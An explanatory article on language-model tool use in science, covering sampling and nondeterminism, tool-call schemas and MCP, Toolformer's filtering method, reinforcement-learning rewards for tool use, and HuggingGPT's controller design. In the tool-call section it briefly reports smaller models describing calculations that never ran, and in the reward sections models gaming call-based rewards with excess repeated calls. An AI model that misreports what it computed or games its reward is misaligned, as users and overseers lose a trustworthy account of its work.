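# How Language Models Use Tools in Scientific Work: Design Choices and Their Consequences

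## What it means for a language model to use a tool

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It does every task, whether answering a question, summarising a paper or planning an experiment, by writing one fragment of text at a time. A tool is a separate program that runs when the model writes a request for it and then returns its result to the model. In scientific work, tools include calculators, search engines, databases of molecules and genes, simulation programs, specialised prediction models, and the software that controls laboratory instruments.

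Anyone who builds a system in which a language model uses tools has to decide which parts of a task to leave to the model's reasoning and which to give to a fixed program. That choice affects how accurate the results are, whether another laboratory can reproduce them, and how much harm a mistake can do. It has these effects because of the way a model generates text.

### How a language model produces text

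Language models work on tokens, which are integers that each stand for a fragment of text, such as a short word, part of a long one, or a few digits. *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry* (Caldas Ramos, Collison and White, 2024) explains the procedure for chemists. The network reads all the tokens so far, and its last layer assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The system picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again, until it picks a token that marks the end. Picking a token according to these probabilities is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how often the system picks something other than the most probable token, and at a temperature of zero it should, in principle, always pick the most probable one.

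A network can learn to approximate arithmetic this way, but nothing guarantees that every digit is correct. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to add pairs of random numbers of up to 100 digits. Every model that didn't run code became markedly less accurate as the numbers grew, and most already made some mistakes at 20 digits. Typically, the model had misaligned the two numbers or made a carrying error in a column that summed to 9 or 10. GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, apparently because its tokens hold up to three digits each.

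Those models date from 2025 or earlier. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) notes that commercial models have since improved and often pass larger calculations to a tool, though they still make mistakes. Its own tests covered small models without tools. One of the models, Qwen3.5-2B, got 56% of about 17,000 multiplications right, and its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average, which makes them look much like right ones.

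Training fixes a language model's weights at some date, so they cannot contain last week's retraction or this morning's instrument reading. When asked about either, the model still produces a fluent answer, because sampling always has some most probable token.

Sampling involves chance, so rerunning the same question can produce different answers. Setting the temperature to zero should remove this variation, but in practice it usually does not. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from Thinking Machines, reports that one model produced 80 different texts when it was sent the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

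The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order of the additions. A tiny difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and the rest of the text then builds on that token. When the researchers fixed the order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 texts matched. In a speed test on a smaller model, the improved version of their fix took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the standard software. A laboratory that runs its own model can therefore get identical reruns if it accepts slower output, but a customer of an ordinary commercial service cannot count on them. An ordinary calculator program,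 by contrast, is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output.

### What happens in a tool call

A language model uses a tool by writing a request that other software carries out. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, describes the process. The developer sends the user's question together with a list of tools. Each tool comes with a schema, a machine-readable statement of the inputs it accepts and, in some systems, the output it returns. The model may then write a tool call, which is text that names a tool and gives its inputs, and stop generating. The surrounding software reads the call, runs the program and adds the output to the conversation, and the model continues from there. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* lists three main parts of a call to a Claude tool: an identifier that links the result to the request,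 the tool's name, and an input that conforms to the schema.

The model sees only the schema and the result, never the program's code. After the result arrives, the model samples text again, so it can still make errors that no tool can prevent. Bie and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro added long numbers far better when it could run code. Its remaining mistakes came when it did not call the tool, or called it and copied the answer wrongly. A model can also describe a calculation that never ran. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found this rarely and only in smaller models, but it raises no error message. The log of tool calls is therefore a more reliable record of what was computed than the model's account.

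### One calculation, four ways

Suppose a chemist asks how many grams of sodium chloride there are in 250 mL of a 0.15 M solution. M stands for moles per litre, and a mole of sodium chloride weighs 58.44 g, so the answer is

0.25 L × 0.15 mol/L × 58.44 g/mol = 2.19 g.

Suppose a model without tools is asked how much sodium chloride is needed to make 250 mL of a 0.15 M solution. It writes the answer from memory, perhaps with some working, and generates the formula, the molar mass, the conversion from millilitres and the product by sampling. A current model will very probably give the correct answer, 2.19 g. But 0.15 M is close to the concentration of medical saline, which contains 9 g per litre, and a model that used this familiar figure would write 2.25 g, an error few readers would notice.

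With a calculator, the model sets up the calculation, writes `0.25 * 0.15 * 58.44` as its tool call and reads back 2.1915. The calculator prevents only errors in the multiplication. If the model had written 250 instead of 0.25, the calculator would have returned 2191.5, or more than two kilograms of salt in a quarter of a litre.

The model can instead write a short Python program, which an interpreter runs. This design goes by the name of code as action.

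```python
volume_l = 250 / 1000
concentration = 0.15   # mol per litre
molar_mass = 58.44     # g per mol
print(round(volume_l * concentration * molar_mass, 2))
```

The interpreter now does the unit conversion as well. This hardly matters for a sum this short, but it does for longer calculations. Ran and colleagues describe a problem in which a particle's diameter depends on a correction that itself depends on the diameter. Models that answered in prose often stopped after one substitution, whereas a program could repeat the step until the value settled. A colleague can also read a saved program and run it again. Still, the model wrote every line, and it may write a different program if asked the same question again.

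Finally, the model can pass the volume and concentration to a function that someone has already written and tested: `sodium_chloride_mass(volume_ml=250, concentration_mol_per_l=0.15)`. The function contains the formula, the molar mass, the conversion and the rounding. It can also reject impossible values, such as a concentration of 15 moles per litre, which is far more salt than water can dissolve. A tool is typed if it rejects any call that breaks its schema and otherwise runs the same fixed procedure.

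| Step | From memory | Calculator | Python | Validated function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the two quantities from the question | model | model | model | model |
| Supply the formula | model | model | model | function |
| Supply the molar mass | model | model | model | function |
| Convert mL to L | model | model | interpreter, as the model instructs | function |
| Multiply | model | calculator | interpreter | function |
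| Reject impossible inputs | nobody | nobody | only if the model writes a check | function |

Even in the last column, the model has to match the function to the question. How much else it must do depends on how small the designer makes each tool. *SCP* (2025), a proposal for linking scientific agents, lists functions as small as `get_molar_mass` and `calculate_mass`. Each function is fixed, but a model that combines several of them is constructing part of the method itself.

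Ocampo Osorio, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models*, tested close versions of these four designs with two fairly small open models. They used 1,100 clinical cases, each requiring one of 55 medical calculators. The larger model was right in 28.7% of cases when it had only the start of the patient's note and had to recall the formula. It was right in 83.5% when it was given the formula and the patient's values but still did the arithmetic itself, and in 90.5% when it wrote a program from the same information. For the smaller model, the gain from writing a program was too small to distinguish from chance. A library of 22 hand-written functions, given the correct values, was right on all 440 cases it covered and gave no answer on the other 660.

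Most of the improvement, then, came from supplying the right formula and inputs, and little came from running code. Truncated notes explain some of the improvement, since by the authors' estimate they lowered scores by 4 to 12 points. But when the larger model was given the whole note and wrote programs without being supplied the formula or values, it still scored only 44.7%.

Other clinical work also favours fixed functions over freshly written code. Goodell, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model agents can use tools to perform clinical calculations*, compared three aids: retrieved reference text, a code interpreter and task-specific calculators. The calculators did best. They cut the wrong answers of GPT-based agents from 64% to 4.8%, according to the review *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*

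It is less clear how far this carries over to the strongest models. On the 436 atmospheric-science problems that Ran and colleagues collected, GPT-5.5 with reasoning switched on scored 97.6%, and across models, running code improved accuracy only modestly over working in prose. Most of the errors that persisted in strong models were errors of judgement, in which the model applied a textbook method that the conditions of the problem ruled out. A validated function does not prevent these errors, because the model still chooses which function to use. Validated formulas can also become outdated, and a fixed function will keep returning the outdated answer. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues checked the 55 medical formulas against the literature and flagged 16, four of which current guidelines have replaced.

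These designs have forerunners from 2021 and 2022. OpenAI researchers trained a model on worked solutions to which they had added calculator annotations. When the model later wrote such an annotation, a calculator filled in the result. OpenAI's WebGPT searched and read web pages through a text-only browser. AI21 Labs' MRKL routed each question to a suitable module, such as a calculator or a database. Program-aided language models wrote their reasoning as code, which an interpreter ran to get the answer. In 2023, Toolformer let a model work out from its own training text where a tool call would help.

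### Thought, action, observation

The salt question needs one call at most, but research tasks usually need several, each depending on the result of the one before. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), whose title joins "reason" and "act", introduced the standard pattern for this. The model writes a thought, takes an action such as a search, and then reads the result, called an observation. For the salt problem, the first thought might be that the molar mass is missing. The action is to look it up, and the observation is 58.44. In a second round, the model sends the multiplication to a calculator, and it then gives the answer with a last action, "finish".

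An agent chooses from a set of possible actions *A* based on its context, the record of its actions and observations so far. ReAct expands this set to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is all of language. An action from *L*, called a thought, is added to the context the agent uses to choose its next action, but it doesn't affect the outside world or return an observation.

In the original tests of ReAct, Google's PaLM model had a simple interface to Wikipedia. On a task of checking factual claims, ReAct scored 60.9%, against 56.3% for reasoning without search and 58.9% for searching without written thoughts. On questions that need facts from several articles, it scored slightly lower than pure reasoning, 27.4% against 29.4%. Yao and colleagues then read a sample of 200 transcripts from the second task. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures of pure reasoning and none of ReAct's.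 But reasoning errors, including loops in which the model repeated the same step, accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures, against 16% for pure reasoning. In another 23% of ReAct's failures, the search had returned nothing useful.

The scores come from a 2022 model and mean little now. The cause of ReAct's gains on another of its tests, a text game about household chores, is also disputed. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) points out that the worked examples in the prompt came from the same class of chore as the test problem, so some of the benefit may have come from that similarity rather than from the thoughts.

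Language models still use tools in this loop, but developers now train them on tool use directly. Anthropic reports optimising Claude on thousands of successful runs with certain standard tools. The surrounding software runs tools and returns the results for as long as the model keeps calling them. A language model in such a loop is an agent. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) describes the two usual ways to end the loop: the model issues the finish action, or the loop reaches a preset limit on the number of rounds.

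### Schemas and the Model Context Protocol

For some time, developers wrote a separate connection for each pairing of model and tool. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) replaces these with one format. *MedMCP-Calc* (2026), a test of models on medical calculators, credits it to Anthropic. MCP first appeared in November 2024 (PPC Land, *MCP forces ad tech to rebuild agent servers as sessions disappear*) and is now an open standard. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) reports close to half a billion downloads of its main software kits a month.

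Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the relevant part of the specification, defines two basic requests. `tools/list` asks a server what tools it has and returns their names, descriptions and schemas. `tools/call` sends a tool's name and its inputs. The salt function could appear in the list like this:

```json
{
  "name": "sodium_chloride_mass",
  "description": "Grams of NaCl in a solution",
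  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "volume_ml": {"type": "number", "minimum": 1},
      "concentration_mol_per_l": {"type": "number", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 6}
    },
    "required": ["volume_ml", "concentration_mol_per_l"]
  }
}
```

This schema rejects a call that omits the volume, gives the concentration as a phrase, or asks for 15 moles per litre. It also rejects a volume of 0.25, entered in litres by mistake, but only because the designer set a minimum of 1 mL. It would not reject a call in which the model entered the volume of a different flask. When a server rejects an input, the Model Context Protocol recommends passing the error message back to the model, which can often correct the call and try again.

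MCP leaves many decisions to whoever builds the system. Servers must validate inputs, but output schemas are optional. The specification recommends but does not require that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. The protocol also does not check whether a tool's science is sound, so a server can offer an obsolete formula and still comply with it.

### Three questions to ask of a system

Three questions help in comparing systems that otherwise look very different. Who chooses the method? Who carries it out? And who checks the result?

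In the salt example, the model still chooses the method, but the calculator or Python program carries it out. With the validated function, the person who wrote it has already made most of that choice. None of the four designs checks the result. The validated function checks only that its inputs are within its limits, so the chemist receives an answer of 2.19 g even if sodium chloride was the wrong salt to ask about.

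*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (Ren, Xie and colleagues, 2025), a survey of scientific agents, divides these systems in a similar way into a planner, an action space (the tools and other operations available), a verifier and a memory. It notes that the planner is usually a language model and often does the verification too. The same model may then choose the method and approve the result, so if it misreads the question at the start, the error can go unnoticed at the end. A separate check does not depend on the model's reading of the question, whether it comes from a program that tests the answer against known limits or from a chemist who knows that a small flask cannot hold two kilograms of salt.

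## Toolformer: a model that teaches itself when to call a tool

A model with access to a calculator still has to learn when to call it. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) had the model itself mark the places in a text where a call would help. Having people mark thousands of texts is expensive, and they might not pick the places where the model needs help. The software adds a tool's result to ordinary text and measures whether the model can then predict the next few words more easily. If it can, the software keeps the call in the text, and the model trains on it.

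The team, mostly at Meta, started from GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights). Toolformer had five tools: a calculator limited to the four basic operations, a Wikipedia search engine, a question-answering model, a translation model and a calendar that returns the date. The software checks tool results only when it prepares the training text, not while Toolformer is running.

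### Sampling and running candidate calls

Toolformer's training data came from a large collection of web pages. One of the paper's examples is the sentence "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or 29%) passed the test." GPT-J reads a prompt with a few hand-written examples of calculator calls, followed by this sentence. At every position in the sentence, the software records the probability that GPT-J would start a call there. By default, it keeps up to five positions with a probability above 5% and samples up to five calls at each. For the calculator and the translator, which have fewer suitable texts, it drops the 5% minimum and keeps up to 20 positions, with up to ten calls at each.

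GPT-J might propose `Calculator(400 / 1400)` and `Calculator(1400 - 400)` just before "29%". The software runs both and gets 0.29 and 1000. It then has to determine which call, if either, belongs in the sentence.

### The loss filter

It does so with a loss, a number that is high when the model gave low probability to the tokens that actually came next:

*L*ᵢ(*z*) = −Σ *w*ⱼ₋ᵢ · ln *p*(*x*ⱼ | *z*, *x*₁ … *x*ⱼ₋₁), summed over *j* = *i*, *i*+1, …, *n*

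Here *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the tokens of the text, *i* is the position of the proposed call, and *z* is whatever the software puts in front of the text. *p* is the probability that the model gives to token *x*ⱼ after reading *z* and all the earlier tokens. The weights *w* shrink with distance from the call. They are 1/3, 4/15, 1/5, 2/15 and 1/15 for the first five tokens and zero after that, so a call counts as useful only if it helps the model predict those five tokens.

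The software computes this loss in three situations. *L*⁺ is the loss when *z* contains the call and its result. *L*⁻ is the smaller of two other losses, one with *z* empty and one with *z* containing the call but no result. The call survives if

*L*⁻ − *L*⁺ ≥ τ_f

where τ_f is a threshold that the designers choose. The call goes in front of the whole text at this stage, and not at position *i*, because GPT-J has not yet trained on texts with calls in the middle.

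Suppose that GPT-J gives the token "29" a probability of 0.02 without help and 0.6 after reading that 400 / 1400 is 0.29, and that nothing else changes. "29" is the first token after the call, so its weight is 1/3, and the loss falls by

(ln 0.6 − ln 0.02) / 3 = ln(30) / 3 = 1.13.

The call passes the paper's default threshold of 1.0 but would fail a threshold of 2.0. If the same improvement came one token later, the loss would drop by only 0.91, and the call would fail at 1.0 too. The version without a result matters because the wording of a call can be a hint. If the text `Calculator(400 / 1400)` had already raised the probability of "29" to 0.3, only the increase from 0.3 to 0.6 would count as the result's contribution, a loss reduction of 0.23. The other candidate, with its result of 1000, presumably doesn't make "29" more likely, so the software discards it.

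Raising the filtering threshold sharply reduces the number of training examples. The filter kept 3,680 examples with calculator calls at a threshold of 0.5, 994 at 1.0, and 138 at 2.0. The team therefore used 0.5 for the calculator and the translator. Wikipedia search still had 60,974 examples at the default threshold of 1.0.

The software then inserts the surviving calls and their results into the original texts, and GPT-J trains on up to 25,000 examples per tool. Apart from the inserted calls, the texts are unchanged, which should protect the model's general abilities. With calls switched off, Toolformer predicted ordinary text as well as a copy of GPT-J trained on the same pages without calls.

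When the finished model writes an arrow after a call's input, the software interrupts it to run the tool. In their tests, Schick and colleagues made the model start a call whenever the opening bracket was among its ten most likely next tokens, even if another token was more likely. They also limited it to one call per question so that it would not keep calling tools forever.

### What the calls added

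The clearest gain was in arithmetic. On ASDiv, a set of school maths word problems, GPT-J scored 7.5% and Toolformer scored 40.4%. With its calls disabled, Toolformer still scored 14.8%, perhaps because it had trained on many worked calculations. About 26 points of the improvement therefore came from running the calculator. GPT-3, a model about 25 times larger, scored 14.0% without tools.

Toolformer did less well on factual questions. On Natural Questions, which collects real search queries, it scored 17.7%, above GPT-J's 12.8% but below GPT-3's 22.6%. The gap with GPT-3 was wider on TriviaQA, where Toolformer scored 48.8% and GPT-3 65.9%. Schick and colleagues blame a crude search engine that often returned irrelevant passages, and Toolformer's inability to rephrase a query and try again. Translation results were also mixed. Fine-tuning on the web pages made the model worse in some languages,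 and on German questions Toolformer with its translator scored below the original GPT-J.

The benefit of tools also depended on model size. The team repeated the training on four smaller models with three of the tools. Models with 124 million and 355 million parameters did about as well with tools as without, except that Wikipedia search helped somewhat. A general benefit appeared only at around 775 million parameters.

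The best evidence of how well Toolformer judged when to call a tool comes from varying the decoding rule on T-REx, a test in which the model completes factual statements. When Toolformer called a tool only if a call was its single most likely next step, it did so for 40.3% of the statements. It got 44.3% of the remaining statements right, compared with 34.9% of the whole set when all calls were disabled, so to some extent it was calling tools for the statements it found harder. When a call only had to be among the ten most likely next steps, Toolformer called a tool for 98.1% of the statements and got only 22.5% of the rest right. Overall accuracy still rose, from 47.8% to 53.5%.

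So the rule that produced the best scores also removed most of the model's selectivity about when to call a tool. On another test, WebQuestions, the model called a tool on just 8.5% of questions under the stricter rule and gained almost nothing, while under the looser rule it called one on every question and gained more than seven points. Much of Toolformer's published performance therefore comes from a designer's decision to make it call tools nearly always, and less from what it had learned about when to call them.

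### Limits of the method

Toolformer cannot chain tools, that is, use one tool's output as another's input. The software samples the calls for each tool independently, so the training text contains no chained calls. The best way to find a footballer's current club is to get the date from the calendar and then look up the club for that date, but Toolformer used the calendar for 0.2% of such questions. On simple date questions that need only the calendar, its score rose from 3.9% to 27.3%.

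The filter also doesn't account for how much time or computation a call takes, so a week-long simulation would have to pass the same test as a multiplication. Useful examples can also be very rare. Schick and colleagues processed more than a million documents to get a few thousand good calculator calls. A specialist chemistry tool would presumably yield even fewer, because its results seldom appear on web pages.

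Fine-tuning also limits the model to the tools it has seen. Mekala, Weston and colleagues (2024) tried to fix this in *TOOLVERIFIER*, a later paper that shares three authors with Toolformer. Their model picks the two best candidate tools from their descriptions, writes a question to distinguish them, answers it, and then chooses. It checks the tool's inputs in a similar way. On 17 tools absent from its training, these checks raised the share of correct calls from 81.4% to 89.5%.

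The most serious problem for scientific use is the criterion itself, because a tool's result can help a model predict a page without being relevant or true. One web page in the training set began "Catch this fast train to success!", and GPT-J proposed a Wikipedia search for "Fast train success", which returned a passage about a rock single from 1971. The result is useless, but it lowered the loss by 0.92, more than a helpful translation of a Portuguese page title did (0.70). The default threshold would reject the search, but the lower threshold used for the calculator would accept a call with that score.

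Another page multiplied Earth's 287 K by 1.74 to estimate that Venus would average 499 K if it had an atmosphere like Earth's. It then divided the planet's real temperature, 735 K, by that estimate. The calculator's answer of 1.47 matched the page, the call scored 1.59, and the paper lists it as useful. The division is correct, but the 499 K estimate is too high. Venus receives about 1.9 times as much sunlight as Earth, and a planet's temperature rises roughly with the fourth root of the sunlight it absorbs, so the estimate should be nearer 340 K. The filter rewarded the call despite this error because it measured only agreement with the page.

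The filter can also discard a correct result. If a page contains an arithmetic error, the correct calculator result makes the printed number less likely, so the filter discards the call. When a finding is new, no existing page contains it, so the filter has no text to compare the result with.

### Rewarding the answer

From 2025, researchers increasingly trained tool use with reinforcement learning instead. The model attempts a task several times, calling real tools, and a program gives each attempt a score, called the reward. Training then makes the choices in the higher-scoring attempts more likely. If the reward depends only on the final answer, nobody has to decide in advance where a call belongs.

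*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model to search. The reward was 1 if the model's final answer exactly matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The model could search, read three passages, and search again with a different query, which Toolformer could not do. Across seven sets of questions, the best version of Qwen2.5-7B trained this way, an open model about the size of GPT-J, averaged 43.1%. A version that received retrieved passages once, before answering, averaged 30.4%, and one trained by reinforcement learning without search averaged 27.6%. The model searched more as training went on.

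The passages a search engine returns appear in the same stream of tokens as the model's own writing, so a naive training program would adjust the model as if it had written them. Jin and colleagues excluded the passages' tokens from the loss. When they included those tokens, the average fell from 43.1% to 34.3%.

*ReTool* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) did the same for a Python interpreter, with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. The team first fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on worked solutions in which code replaced the hand calculations. The model then scored 40.9% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning with the interpreter raised its score to 67.0%. A comparison model that reasoned only in text reached 40.0%, despite more than twice as many training steps. The trained model also learned to repair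 faulty code after reading the error message, although the reward did not take code into account. By the end of training, nearly 98% of its answers contained code.

This is a better criterion than Toolformer's for scientific work because it depends on whether the answer is right. But it limits the training material to questions with known answers that a program can easily check, whereas Toolformer's filter could use any web page. It can also reward a right answer reached through a wrong step.

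Chemistry questions often need several calls in a fixed order, so Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy Is Enough*, scored the calls themselves. Each training question came with a reference chain of two to six tool calls, and a program compared the model's calls with it. One version of the reward gave credit for every reference call the model made and had no penalty for extra ones, so the model learned to make 18.33 calls per question, while the reference chains averaged 3.15. About half the calls were repeats, and in 97% of cases the model used up its allowance of calls without answering. When the reward also depended on the share of the model's calls that were correct, the average dropped to 3.06 and every attempt ended with an answer. Rewarding calls without penalizing extra ones wastes computing time when the tools are database lookups, and would waste reagents if the model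 were controlling a synthesis robot.

The models also gained more from ordinary fine-tuning on the reference chains than from reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B answered 54.0% of the 200 test questions correctly before training, 60.0% after reinforcement learning alone, 65.5% after fine-tuning alone, and 68.5% after both. On Llama-3.1-8B, adding reinforcement learning to the fine-tuned model reduced its score from 69.5% to 64.0%, even though it chose tools slightly better, probably because the reward depended only on the tool calls and not on the final answer.

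Dariani and colleagues also had to discard 57 of their 1,623 training questions because the tools no longer reproduced the reference chains. Some of the tools query live services, and even a typed tool with a fixed interface can give different results when the data behind it changes. A patent check, for example, can return a different answer when the patents change.

Running real tools during training becomes impractical when each call is slow. *SCI-PRM* (2026) gives the examples of protein-folding simulations and complex reaction analyses, which would have to run an enormous number of times during training. It uses a second model to score the reasoning and the tool use without running the tools at every step. This makes training practical, but the reward is then another model's judgement of a calculation rather than the calculation's result.

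### Learning when not to call

Rewarding a model only for correct answers does not discourage unnecessary tool calls. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, found that the number of rounds with tool calls rose by 65% during such training. They also found no consistent relationship between how many calls a model made on a problem and how often it solved that problem without tools. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on problems it nearly always solved without tools, and often made none on problems it nearly always got wrong. Unnecessary calls take time and money, and can lower accuracy.

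The obvious remedy is to penalize every call, but the evidence is mixed. *AdaTIR* (2026) reports that an earlier method of this kind, OTC, reduced a small model's accuracy on mathematics. *ToolSciVer* (2026) adds an efficiency term from OTC to the training of a model that checks scientific claims, using tools that can, for instance, extract values from a chart. Calls fell from 1.05 to 0.74 per claim, and accuracy rose by four to five percentage points on both test sets. The tasks and models differ, so both findings can be right. A penalty probably helps when most of the calls it removes were unnecessary, and hurts otherwise.

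Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, therefore make the penalty depend on how hard the question is for the model. During training the model attempts each question 16 times, and in at least two attempts the software forbids tools, which shows whether the model could have managed alone. The reward for an attempt is

*R*′ = [*d* + (1 − *d*) · e^(−β(*c* − *c*_min))] · *R*

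*R* is the ordinary reward, which for a mathematics problem is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The difficulty *d* is the share of the 16 attempts that failed. The number of calls in this attempt is *c*, the fewest calls in any successful attempt is *c*_min, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Attempts without tools carry no penalty.

If β is 0.5 and a correct attempt uses two more calls than necessary, the exponential term is e⁻¹, or 0.37. On an easy question, where 14 of the 16 attempts succeeded, *d* is 0.125 and the attempt keeps 45% of its reward. On a hard question, where only two succeeded, *d* is 0.875 and the attempt keeps 92%. The smaller penalty on hard questions leaves the model room to explore with tools.

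Compared with a standard form of reinforcement learning, the method raised Qwen2.5-7B's score for overlap with the reference answer from 46.8 to 51.6 on four sets of factual questions, and cut calls from 2.87 to 2.08 per question. On mathematics, accuracy rose from 60.2% to 63.5%, but the number of calls barely changed (0.96 and 0.99), so the saving, at least for this model, was in searches. Chen and colleagues also changed how much each token counts in training, so the penalty may not account for all of the improvement in the answers.

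*CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) identifies a weakness in rewards that use a term like *c*_min. The term comes from the model's own attempts, so the standard tightens as the model learns to call less, and training can drift towards a model that never calls a tool. Once every attempt at a question makes zero calls, comparing the attempts can't show whether a call would have helped. One of the paper's comparison models, with 27 billion parameters, collapsed towards this state partway through training.

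Their alternative sets a fixed budget of calls for each task before training starts, based on a solution known to work. The reward also depends on how much of the necessary evidence the model found, and it penalizes repeated calls twice as heavily. In 221 runs on GAIA, a test made up of long tasks with web pages and files, Ye and colleagues judged that 68% of all calls could be removed without breaking the chain of evidence. A user can ask the trained model for low or high effort with a tag in the prompt. Across three model sizes and both effort levels, five of the six combinations solved more GAIA tasks with fewer calls than the untrained model. On other question sets, the middle-sized model made fewer calls but lost some accuracy. Unlike Toolformer, the method penalizes calls, but the penalty is per call, so a long simulation would count no more than a web search.

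### Training on scientific problems

Most of these experiments used school mathematics or trivia. *Adapting While Learning* (Lyu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) used problems in climate science, epidemiology, physical dynamics and partial differential equations (PDEs), where the tools are simulators and numerical solvers. It mostly used fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, and divided the fine-tuning into two parts.

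In the first part, the model solves each training question with a simulator and then trains to give the same solution without it. In the second, the software tests how often the model can answer each question alone. If its accuracy is above a threshold, the question counts as easy, and the model continues to train on the direct answer. Otherwise the question counts as hard, and the model trains on a record of the correct tool calls. The software sorts the questions again at the start of every pass through the data, so a question can move from hard to easy as the model improves.

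The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Llama-3.1-8B before and after this training. The average also covers two existing sets of mathematics and science problems.

| Model and access to tools | Climate | Epidemiology | PDEs | Dynamics | Average of six sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no tools | 39.2 | 18.9 | 20.8 | 26.8 | 30.2 |
| Original, tools required | 77.5 | 57.8 | 61.7 | 59.3 | 57.6 |
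| Trained, no tools | 81.7 | 51.1 | 75.0 | 56.1 | 59.3 |
| Trained, free to choose | 83.3 | 74.4 | 78.3 | 64.2 | 66.1 |

Lyu and colleagues point out that the trained model beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the four new sets, but those models had to answer without tools, so that comparison isn't very informative. The comparison with the original Llama is more informative. The trained model did better when free to choose whether to use tools than the original did when forced to use them. Having tools available helped the trained model most in epidemiology.

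The model's choice of when to use tools improved less. The team measured it by averaging the share of easy questions that the model answered directly and the share of hard ones for which it used a tool. A model that always called tools, or never did, would score 50%. The original Llama scored 51.2% and the trained one 63.9%, which is still far from reliable. On open-ended tasks, a version with additional preference training made fewer calls. The average fell from 7.21 to 2.70 on climate tasks, such as proposing a policy that keeps warming below a limit, and from 2.80 to 0.42 in epidemiology. In both fields, more of its proposals met the requirements than the original model's did.

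The most surprising result is in the climate column, where the trained model did better from memory than the original model had done with the simulator. It had learned much of what the simulator would have output, at least for questions of the kind it trained on. The team generated the questions by filling templates with different values and then split them at random into training and test sets, so the result does not show that the model could handle a new kind of climate question.

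For everyday use, answering from memory is cheaper and faster. In research, though, an answer from memory leaves no tool call in the log for a colleague to rerun, and if someone corrects the simulator, the model will keep giving the old values until it is retrained. The scores do not reflect either problem. A laboratory might reasonably want the model to make the call even when it already knows the answer, and most of the rewards described here would discourage that. The reward from Ye and colleagues is a partial exception, since it penalizes a correct answer that gathered no evidence as though the model had used its whole budget of calls.

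## HuggingGPT: a controller that assigns work to specialist models

Toolformer could not feed one tool's result into another, and each new tool required more training. *HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song et al., 2023) avoided both limits by describing the tools in the language model's prompt instead of changing its weights. It uses ChatGPT as a controller, a language model that splits a request into subtasks and assigns each one to another model or tool. The tools are specialist models from Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish a model. Each specialist does one narrow job, such as finding objects in a photograph or turning text into speech. HuggingGPT supported 24 kinds of task involving text, images, audio and video.

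### From request to reply

HuggingGPT has four stages: task planning, model selection, task execution and response generation. One request in the paper was "read the image example.jpg for me", and the image showed an invoice number. In the planning stage, the controller reads the request along with a list of permitted task types and a few worked examples. It then writes a task list:

```json
[
  {"task": "image-to-text", "id": 0, "dep": [-1],
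   "args": {"image": "example.jpg"}},
  {"task": "text-to-speech", "id": 1, "dep": [0],
   "args": {"text": "<resource-0>"}}
]
```

The `dep` field lists the tasks that must finish first, and −1 means there are none. The `args` field holds the inputs. The text for the speech task does not exist yet, so the controller writes the placeholder `<resource-0>`, which stands for the output of task 0.

Next, the controller selects a model for each task. For the image, it chose a Microsoft model that reads printed text. The surrounding software ran that model, got "INVOICE NO: 18301/102/T0305", replaced the placeholder with this text and started the speech model. (Tasks that do not depend on each other run at the same time.) Finally, the controller read the plan and all the outputs and wrote a reply with a link to the audio file.

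An ordinary program fills in the placeholder, so the controller cannot get a digit wrong in the invoice number sent to the speech model. It can still get one wrong in the reply, which it writes itself.

The controller writes the whole plan before it sees any result, whereas a ReAct agent chooses each action after reading the previous observation. Shen and colleagues saw drawbacks in both approaches. Planning step by step takes many more calls to the language model, and one bad step can lead to an endless loop. A complete plan needs only one call, but the controller doesn't revise it as results come in. If the image had contained no text, the speech model would have read out whatever the first model returned. A fixed plan is a serious limitation in research, where the result of one analysis often determines what the next should be.

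### Choosing models by popularity

Hugging Face has too many models to describe in one prompt, so HuggingGPT's software keeps only the models with the right task type, ranks them by downloads, and shows the controller the descriptions of the top *K*. The controller picks one and gives a reason. In a footnote, Shen and colleagues justify the ranking by suggesting that downloads reflect quality to some extent.

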